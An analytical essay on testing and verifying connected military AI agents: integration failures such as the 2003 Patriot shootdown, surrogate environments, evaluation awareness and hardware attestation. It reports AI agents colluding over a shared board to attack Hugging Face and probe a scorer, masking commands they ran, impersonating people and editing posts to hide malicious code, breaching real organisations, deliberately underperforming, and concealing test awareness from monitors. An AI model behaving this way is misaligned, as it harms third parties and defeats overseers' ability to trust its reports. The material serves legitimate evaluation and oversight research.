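The analyst agent's morning summary may go to an officer, who can ask whether the tanker in it is real, or to another program. Suppose a second agent uses the summary to decide where drones should look, and a third uses the drones' pictures to draft a list of possible targets. Three offices each bought one of these agents and tested it separately. All three agents passed, but nobody has run them together.

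### Systems of systems

Engineers call an arrangement like this a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gives the usual definition, which has two conditions and does not depend on size or distance. Each part must be able to do useful work when disconnected from the rest, and its owners must actually run it, at least partly, for their own purposes. An air defence network qualifies if different bodies buy and command its radars, missile batteries and command posts, but a single missile does not, because nobody operates its motor and its sensor separately.

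The definition matters for testing because nobody controls all the parts. Maier traces many problems to developers who overestimate their control over the whole system. The office that owns the analyst agent can freeze its own model and prompt, but the office that owns the drone agent may replace that agent's model next week.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the connected whole that no part shows alone. It is often the reason for connecting the parts, as in an air defence network where one unit's radar can direct another unit's missile. It can also be unwelcome. Maier notes that the protocols governing Internet traffic are prone to network-wide disruption, and that engineers had to choose the protocols' settings carefully to keep the network from collapsing.

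### How parts that pass can fail together

Connected AI systems may each pass their own tests and still make different assumptions. For example, an analyst agent might write "probable" for anything above 60% likely, while a targeting agent takes the word to mean 90%.

Connected agents can also create a feedback loop. If the drone agent sends more drones wherever the summary mentions activity, the drones will detect more trucks, and the next summary will mention more activity. If drones and sightings both rise by 20% each round, reported activity doubles in four rounds even if the number of trucks stays the same. Testing the analyst agent on a fixed set of documents cannot reveal this, because the agent's output never affects its next input.

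Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an officer asks three agents a question and accepts the majority answer. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three share a model and make the same mistakes, the majority can be wrong 5% of the time, and the officer will take their agreement as confirmation.

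Responsibility can also become unclear between offices. The officer who approves a target may assume that the intelligence staff checked the report behind it, while the intelligence staff assume that the officer will. Each office could truthfully declare that a person supervises its agent, even if no one had checked the report.

### Counting the combinations

If a network has ten components, such as models, databases and radios, and three versions of each are in service, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations with one version of each. By the rule of three, it takes 300 tasks without a failure to bound one configuration's failure rate at 1%, so testing them all would take nearly 18 million tasks.

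Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests than testing every configuration. Ten components with three versions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, for a total of 405. Each full configuration covers 45 of these combinations, and 15 well-chosen configurations can cover all 405. If version 2 of a radio garbles messages to version 3 of a database, at least one of the 15 will include both.

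Pairwise tests can still miss a failure that requires three particular versions. There are 3,240 combinations of three versions, and each test covers 120 of them, so 15 tests leave at least 1,440 untried. Pairwise tests also vary only the factors that testers list. Software versions are easy to list, but the order in which messages arrive and the contents of an agent's memory are not. Even when a test includes the faulty pair, a rare fault may not appear.

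### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the Tornado as it began its descent.

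The board found eight contributory factors. The last column of the table is not the board's own classification.

| Contributory factor | What the board found | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF | It had failed, probably from a loss of power, without warning the crew | A part |
| Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles | They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so a descending jet could match them | A part |
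| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Integration |
| The battery's isolation | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace | Integration |
| Aircraft routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions and reach of the Patriot batteries | Integration |
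| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | Integration |
| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent the crew from firing on a misidentified friendly aircraft | Rules and people |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Rules and people |

The missile criteria are a borderline case. They worked as programmed but were too broad for an airspace full of friendly jets.

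Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Patriot system treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew had no way of knowing whether theirs was replying. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority query every aircraft after take-off, which would test the aircraft and the network together.

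Several conditions had to coincide for the accident to happen. The board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, and that the track would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited. A test of paired faults might have combined a failed IFF with missing codes, but the accident also involved a particular descent, a missile battery that was cut off and a crew trained to fire quickly. FlightGlobal, drawing partly on a separate American report, adds that the newly trained crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

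A Patriot missile also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The British inquiry did not investigate that case, so its explanation may not apply there.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The Patriot and Tornado crews were on the same side. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks uses the term miscoordination for failures between agents with a common goal. It uses conflict for failures between agents with different goals, and collusion for cases where agents cooperate when they are not supposed to. In July 2026, agents colluded on a large scale during a safety test.

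OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit the weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that this did not happen.

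The sandboxes all had access to one internal software service, which the agents used as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its systems.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden text without doing the exercise, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

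The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, although many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

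One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A test of a single agent could have measured whether it hesitates, but not how it responds when another agent tells it to continue.

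OpenAI later ran a controlled comparison on the same benchmark. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and scaffold from OpenAI's commercial products. These experiments, which OpenAI's technical report describes as preliminary, suggest that the incident overstates the danger of a well-protected product.

The technical report attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the communication was not a one-off, because agents had been leaving each other notes on the same service during training since May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who handled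 an outage on 5 July did not understand the board's significance. Repairs wiped the board, testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built another.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and examined only the dates and questions agreed with the company. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. Their counts are approximate, though the main findings rest on messages and reasoning they could read directly.

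The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they ran one command when they had run another. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A rival state could not easily settle such a disagreement. It would also have to worry about whether the agents were isolated from each other, because OpenAI could have declared in good faith that they were and been wrong.

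### The Pentagon's guidance on integration

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has published a framework for testing AI as part of a system of systems. It covers functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. For the three agents in the example, testers might check that the drone agent interprets the analyst agent's wording correctly, that an update to one agent does not break another, and that a false document fed to the first does not influence what the third does. The gap in responsibility between offices falls under a companion framework, which covers the people who work with the system.

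The office describes the frameworks as a first step and a basis for more detailed guidance. They set out what testers should consider, so two programs could follow them and still test different combinations. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the Air Force, found that integrating AI into a larger system adds "formidable new complexities" and requires entirely new approaches to testing. It also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department. Maier's condition about separate owners can therefore be met even within one service.

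Testers who follow the guidance still need access to the other systems, which can be hard to get even between allies. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* gives difficulty in getting American technical data in a compatible format as one reason for the delay in publishing the Tornado inquiry.

### When the other system belongs to a rival

OpenAI could shut down all its agents once it understood what they were doing, but nobody could do that if half of them belonged to another army. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* sorts groups of connected systems by the strength of their central authority, from directed systems under central management to virtual ones with none. Two opposing forces resemble a virtual system, except that Maier assumes the owners chose to cooperate. American and Chinese systems that watch each other's ships are connected even if nobody wants them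 to be, because each side's actions are inputs to the other side's systems.

Suppose the American and Chinese sides each have ten components, and each component has three versions. That makes 1,710 possible pairings between versions of different components. Each state can test the 405 pairings on its own side, but neither can test the 900 that pair an American component with a Chinese one. Payne could set language models against each other in his simulated crises because he had access to all of them.

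A simple model shows how two systems that pass their tests separately can escalate together. Suppose the American system answers any rise in China's military alert level with a rise 1.2 times as large. American testers try it against a simulated opponent that answers with 0.8 times the rise it sees. Each full exchange multiplies the rise by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the crisis fades. Chinese testers run the same test on their own system, which also answers with 1.2 times the rise it sees, and get the same result. When the real systems meet, each exchange multiplies the rise by 1.44, and after five exchanges it is about six times as large. Both sides reported their results honestly, but they had tested against an opponent that reacted less strongly than the real one.

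Human approval at each step could break the cycle if the officers have time to think and can tell that the other side is reacting to them. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide, and its information was wrong.

Each state could instead test whether its own system stays within a limit that does not depend on the opponent. If neither system responds with more than it observes, the multiplier for an exchange cannot exceed 1. The limit needs a margin for error, because the multiplier can reach 1.21 if both sides' sensors read 10% too high. If each side limits its response to 0.9 times what it observes, the multiplier is at most about 0.98 even with those errors, and the crisis dies down.

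The two states would have to agree on a common scale, including whether switching on a radar counts for more than moving a destroyer 20 miles. Commanders might still reject the limit, because a rival who knew about it could advance in small steps, confident that every response would be weaker than the provocation.

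## Can a substitute environment stand in for a classified one?

In the escalation example, American and Chinese testers each ran their own system against a simulated opponent that reacted less strongly than the real one, and both got a reassuring result. The simulated opponent was a simple surrogate environment, a substitute test setting built to resemble an operational one that testers may not see. Outside testers of a classified system will often have nothing better. How much they can learn depends on how closely the substitute matches the real setting, and someone who has seen both usually has to check the match.

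### What testers can imitate

To test the analyst agent without classified material, testers would need substitutes for its documents, tools and network. They could write synthetic intercepts by hand or generate them with a language model. They could simulate the tools by having a second model answer each database query with a plausible result, so that no real database is at risk. They could also build a mock network of machines that nobody depends on, like the simulated companies in AISI's hacking tests.

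A substitute environment can be unrealistic or inconsistent. Invented intercepts may lack the half-heard names and missing pages of real ones, and a mock network may lack the clutter that builds up over years of use. A simulated database may give two positions for the same ship.

Simulation can replace open-air tests and help testers get more out of the live tests they do run, according to Jordan and Sparrow (2025) in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses. To decide whether a simulation is good enough, the Pentagon requires verification, validation and accreditation of models and data. In verification, engineers check that the simulation works as its designers specified. In validation, they compare it with the real world, as closely as its intended use requires. In accreditation, an official decides that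 it is acceptable for that use.

An accreditation covers only the stated use. A surrogate of the analyst agent's office might be good enough to measure how often the agent cites the wrong report. But if the surrogate's mail system has only three addresses, it would be a poor test of whether the agent sends secrets to the wrong reader.

Jordan and Sparrow describe synthetic data as both a solution and a potential problem for AI. They also ask whether testers can characterise an AI system's worst-case behaviour well enough to support accreditation. The Pentagon's published guidance on generative models does not resolve that question.

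### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published an unusually thorough attempt to validate a surrogate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether replaying old conversations with an unreleased model could predict how often it would misbehave after release. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in service and cut each one off after a user's message.
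2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

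The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, its own staff, and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about a tool's results.

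In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 comparisons. The scale is logarithmic because the rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 replies. A correlation this high shows that the method can tell rare misbehaviour from common misbehaviour, but individual forecasts can still be several times too high or too low. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

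OpenAI already had a conventional test for nine categories of forbidden content, which used real prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, there were 27 changes in the rates for these categories, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13 (92%) and the conventional test for seven (54%). Across all 27 changes, the simulation got the direction right for 20 and the conventional test for 16.

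The simulation did less well against a much cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The cruder forecast was closer in 9 of 20 categories. The simulation was no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had registered in advance, so their main hypothesis failed. However, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about those categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones they will be.

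The researchers corrected an error in the comparison with the conventional test after they had seen the outcomes, and they say that the final result, which barely reached statistical significance, should not count as confirmatory. They made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release because they had improved their software, but none of them had looked at the real results by then.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better estimate. The method was better at discovering the behavior than at predicting its frequency. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations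 would have found it before release, according to the researchers' retrospective analysis.

### Why the environment caused the largest errors

Williams and colleagues worked out how much of the error came from the replay environment and how much from changes in what users asked. First, they had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations and compared the results with its real record. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the environment. Then, to isolate the effect of the changed conversations, they kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's older ones.

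Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that served customers, which they have since fixed. Tools pose a harder problem because they depend on things outside the conversation. A web search gives different results a month later, and a file may no longer be there. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

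Changed inputs caused little error when one ChatGPT model replaced another, but the users and the product were largely the same. When a chatbot becomes an analyst agent, the inputs are almost entirely new, and the earlier upper-bound calculation gives 100%. Engineers who repaired the environment but kept the old inputs would still have a poor surrogate.

Even within ChatGPT, the inputs varied over time. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison. The researchers concluded that sampling only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. A substitute environment modelled on an intelligence service's work would also become outdated quickly, especially at the start of a war.

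### Simulated tools and public conversations

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

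To measure realism, researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean it was guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This is stronger evidence than the judge's choices, because the judge and the simulator were the same model and could share blind spots.

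Outsiders don't have access to the coding sessions or the private ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers also tried a public substitute. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Independent evaluators usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned actions rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference was not statistically significant.

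An outsider with old public data can learn something about a chatbot. But WildChat came from ChatGPT, and the researchers compared forecasts based on it with ChatGPT's real record, which is about as favourable a match as an outsider could hope for. They caution that a public proxy for agents would need separate validation.

### Models that recognise tests

A surrogate can also fail because the model recognizes it as one. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy labeled 98.9–100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for signs that it suspected a test while working. The scheming tests in the table check whether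 a model will deceive or undermine the people it works for, and MonorepoBench is a private coding test.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | MonorepoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 99.51% |
| The chain of thought mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 0% |
| The chain of thought considers how someone will check or grade the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 16.91% |

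Independent work supports the general finding. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In every family of closed models, the newest did best. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the related point that asking a model about an exchange does not show whether it recognised the test while answering.

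Li and colleagues also found a flaw in replayed conversations. The older messages carry the style of the model that wrote them, and replacing as many as the last nine did not remove that style's effect. They recommend replaying conversations from the same family of models. Following that advice would be a problem for the Pentagon, which has stopped using Claude. If it tests an OpenAI replacement on its old Claude conversations, the new model will be continuing work in another model's style.

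*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to build a more convincing substitute environment. AISI reverse-engineered the tools and requests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and compared simulated sessions with its staff's real ones. On ordinary coding tasks, most of the models tested did no better than chance at telling them apart, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the simulation when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

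A model can recognize a test from the task alone, since ordinary use rarely gives it the kind of opportunity the test does. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the model will face the same tasks in deployment, because it would then be just as suspicious there. This is somewhat reassuring for the analyst agent, whose real documents are full of things that look like test material. But it also means that the agent might mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

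Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. O'Brien describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers but deliberately submitted a failing score. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had only a limited effect. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

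A model may also notice that it is being tested without saying so. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which O'Brien also reports, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%.

According to the most recent evidence, the bias can go in either direction, which makes it harder to correct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, close to its result in AISI's September test, for which AISI had named simulation awareness as a limitation. In 89% of the new runs, Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were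 fabricated, so the 32% may be too high.

Anthropic's later models did much better, with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But these models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models improved or just recognised the test. If they just recognised it, the low figures are weak evidence of what the models would do on a real network.

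### Tests that reached real organisations

Mistakes inside a surrogate can have effects outside it, although testers usually assume they won't. In July 2026, AISI discovered that this had happened in one of its own tests. Agents were attempting a hacking challenge on a mock network, and AISI had left their internet access on so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

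In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

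The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring caught the activity when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real harm but says the margin was narrow in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests.

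AISI points out that no agent escaped its sandbox, since the testers had opened the connection themselves. In other cases, the boundary was faulty. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the same month were also being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

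In the AISI case, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated in its reasoning. To test how firmly it held to this, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before it submitted the code. They added statements to the model's summary of its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let it continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it still attacked in every sample. When they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In 3 of 25 samples, it attacked even though the summary also contained a section with instructions not to.

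Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because all the mistaken arguments they found favoured continuing the task. They add that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, since the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Their replays were simulations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the original attack was on a real person.

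Realism therefore adds risk. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. Without it, some agents would fail for lack of a tool, and the test would understate their abilities. AISI now wants testers to justify such access each time. A mistake with this access could be far worse in a military test. Suppose Chinese testers build a copy of an American logistics network, set an agent to attack it, and leave a working route to the real one. If the agent took that route, American officials would see an intrusion from a military address. The testers might truthfully explain that it was an accident, but an attacker would give the same explanation.

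### Who could vouch for a surrogate

The Pentagon could replay past conversations on its own classified networks if it kept them, but a rival can't. Even the Pentagon would have no past traffic to replay for a new agent. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a night would need more than six months to produce 200,000 steps, and by then the service would probably have changed its prompt or model. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results do not show robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do. Giving a chat assistant write access to an intelligence database is such a change.

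The analyst agent's operators would need cleared evaluators, testers whom the state has approved to see secrets. The evaluators could run the agent in the surrogate, compare its failure rates there with its real record, and report the difference. Williams and colleagues made the same comparison when GPT-5.4 redid its own conversations. This would validate the surrogate without revealing any documents, although the failure rates might be sensitive. Before the first deployment there would be no real record, so the evaluators would have to get one from operational tests with real analysts.

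Evaluators should report the worst error as well as the typical one. A substitute environment that is usually accurate to within a factor of two may still be off by a factor of 21 for one kind of failure, and an enemy would want to exploit that failure.

AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 is a partial precedent for tiered access. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Similarly, a defence ministry could let a cleared team read the real intercepts and give a wider group the surrogate and the comparison. The precedent is only partial because AISI and Anthropic chose to cooperate, and the sensitive details were mostly about ordinary people and a test network.

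Government test bodies are more independent of the developer than its own staff are, but they depend on the state for their clearances and salaries. A cleared evaluator whose honest report embarrasses the military service may lose access to the next system. An ally's evaluators would have somewhat less to fear, but Beijing would be unlikely to regard a British certificate for an American AI agent as neutral.

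A rival could instead build a surrogate from public material, such as ship-tracking data, commercial satellite images and old declassified reports. If it could also obtain the model, it could look for general tendencies and compare versions, as outsiders did with WildChat, though less accurately. But it would not know the agent's system prompt or tools. The simulator that fooled GPT-5.4 about half the time could copy real sessions, code and tool results. Without them, it succeeded 11.6% of the time, and a rival's simulator would start from roughly the same position.

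The two states could also design a surrogate together from open material and each run its own agent in it. Both could inspect every invented document and simulated tool, so neither would have to trust the other about the test itself. But a state might still train its agent on the surrogate until it behaved perfectly there. And if American evaluators reported that the surrogate matched their classified network to within a factor of two, the Chinese side could check only their work on the surrogate, because it could not see the network.

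## Can hardware prove that the tested system is the one running?

Even if a surrogate matched the classified network perfectly, a rival could still doubt that the agent running on the network was the one tested. A manifest of hashes, like the one Su and colleagues tested, would settle this only if the operator could not forge it.

Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, using a key that the machine's owner cannot read. In remote attestation, a distant party uses these signed records to check what a machine is running.

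### From hashes to a signed report

The procedure has five steps:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each component before running it, beginning with the most basic software.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value in a register, a small store that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. The final value depends on every component and on the order of loading.
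3. The verifying state sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the register value and the random number together. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifying state checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It then compares the register value with a reference value that the testers calculated from the system they examined.

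Suppose the analyst agent consists only of weights, a system prompt and a tool list. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, so this example uses three-digit numbers instead. The register starts at 0. For each component, the chip multiplies the register's value by 7, adds that component's hash and keeps the last three digits. After the test, an engineer changes one tool so that it can write to a database as well as read it, which changes the tool list's hash.

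| Component | Hash in the tested system | Register | Hash after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| System prompt | 275 | 159 | 275 | 159 |
| Tool list | 638 | 751 | 904 | 017 |

The reference value is 751 and the chip signs 017, so the check fails. The operator cannot send last month's report of 751 instead, because it contains last month's random number. If the operator also sends a log of the individual hashes, the verifying state can repeat the arithmetic and see that the tool list changed. If the operator changed the 904 in the log to 638, the log would produce 751, which does not match the signed value of 017.

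An operator could easily cheat the toy rule by loading one more file with the hash 632, which would bring the register back to 751. With real hash functions, finding such a file is impractical.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a similar procedure on a security chip emulated in software. The checking program accepted a valid report with a fresh random number, flagged a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old report and a forged record of the agent's action attached to a valid report. Because the chip was emulated and a short code stood in for the model file, the experiment tests the logic of the procedure but not how well a real chip resists tampering.

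### Three prototypes and their costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a test score to a particular model. The auditor and the model's owner each send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from whoever runs the machine. The environment decrypts the files, runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed report ties that result to hashes of the weights, test code and questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the owner never sees the questions, so the owner cannot train the model on them.

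When the model goes into service, another protected environment loads it only if its hash matches that of the audited model. Each answer to a user comes with a report that links the answer to the model and the test result.

The prototype ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's protected environments, which could not use the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, while the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the unprotected processors. At 1.84 tokens a second, the analyst agent would process about 66,000 tokens in a ten-hour night, compared with 7.3 million on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with GPUs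 that have their own protected mode.

The researchers also had to compress the model to make it fit, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Compression changes the hash of the weights, which would normally void their certificate. The protocol therefore compresses the model inside a protected environment, which signs a report linking the old hash to the new one.

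Newer hardware appears to remove most of the performance overhead. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs whole agents in the protected modes of AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Starting a separate protected machine for each agent took about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents inside one and measures the shared parts only once. The paper reports that Omega is as fast as an unprotected deployment.

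Omega's signed identity for an agent covers the model, the prompts and any weights added by fine-tuning, so it would reveal whether an operator had loaded retrained weights beside an unchanged certified file. Software outside the agent's reach also checks every tool call against a written policy and records it in a tamper-evident log.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the attestation report covers only a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The developer loads the agent after the measurement, so its prompt and design stay secret. The user's check caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 altered reports and all 100 altered answers. The protected set-up was 25–38% slower, and each report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times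 as much as the small one that would have been enough without the protection.

A state could use this design to keep its agent secret and prove only that a program blocking unapproved messages is running. But the report would be valid even if the program worked badly. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues also warn that the hidden agent might bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the protected environment. They suggest limiting the hidden part to prompts, which cannot run as code. The analyst agent can run code, so the state would have to run that code somewhere else.

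### Changes after start-up

If the engineer in the example changes the tool at 3 a.m., while the agent is running, the register may still hold 751 at 4 a.m. A report signed then would match the reference value unless software on the machine also measures what it loads later.

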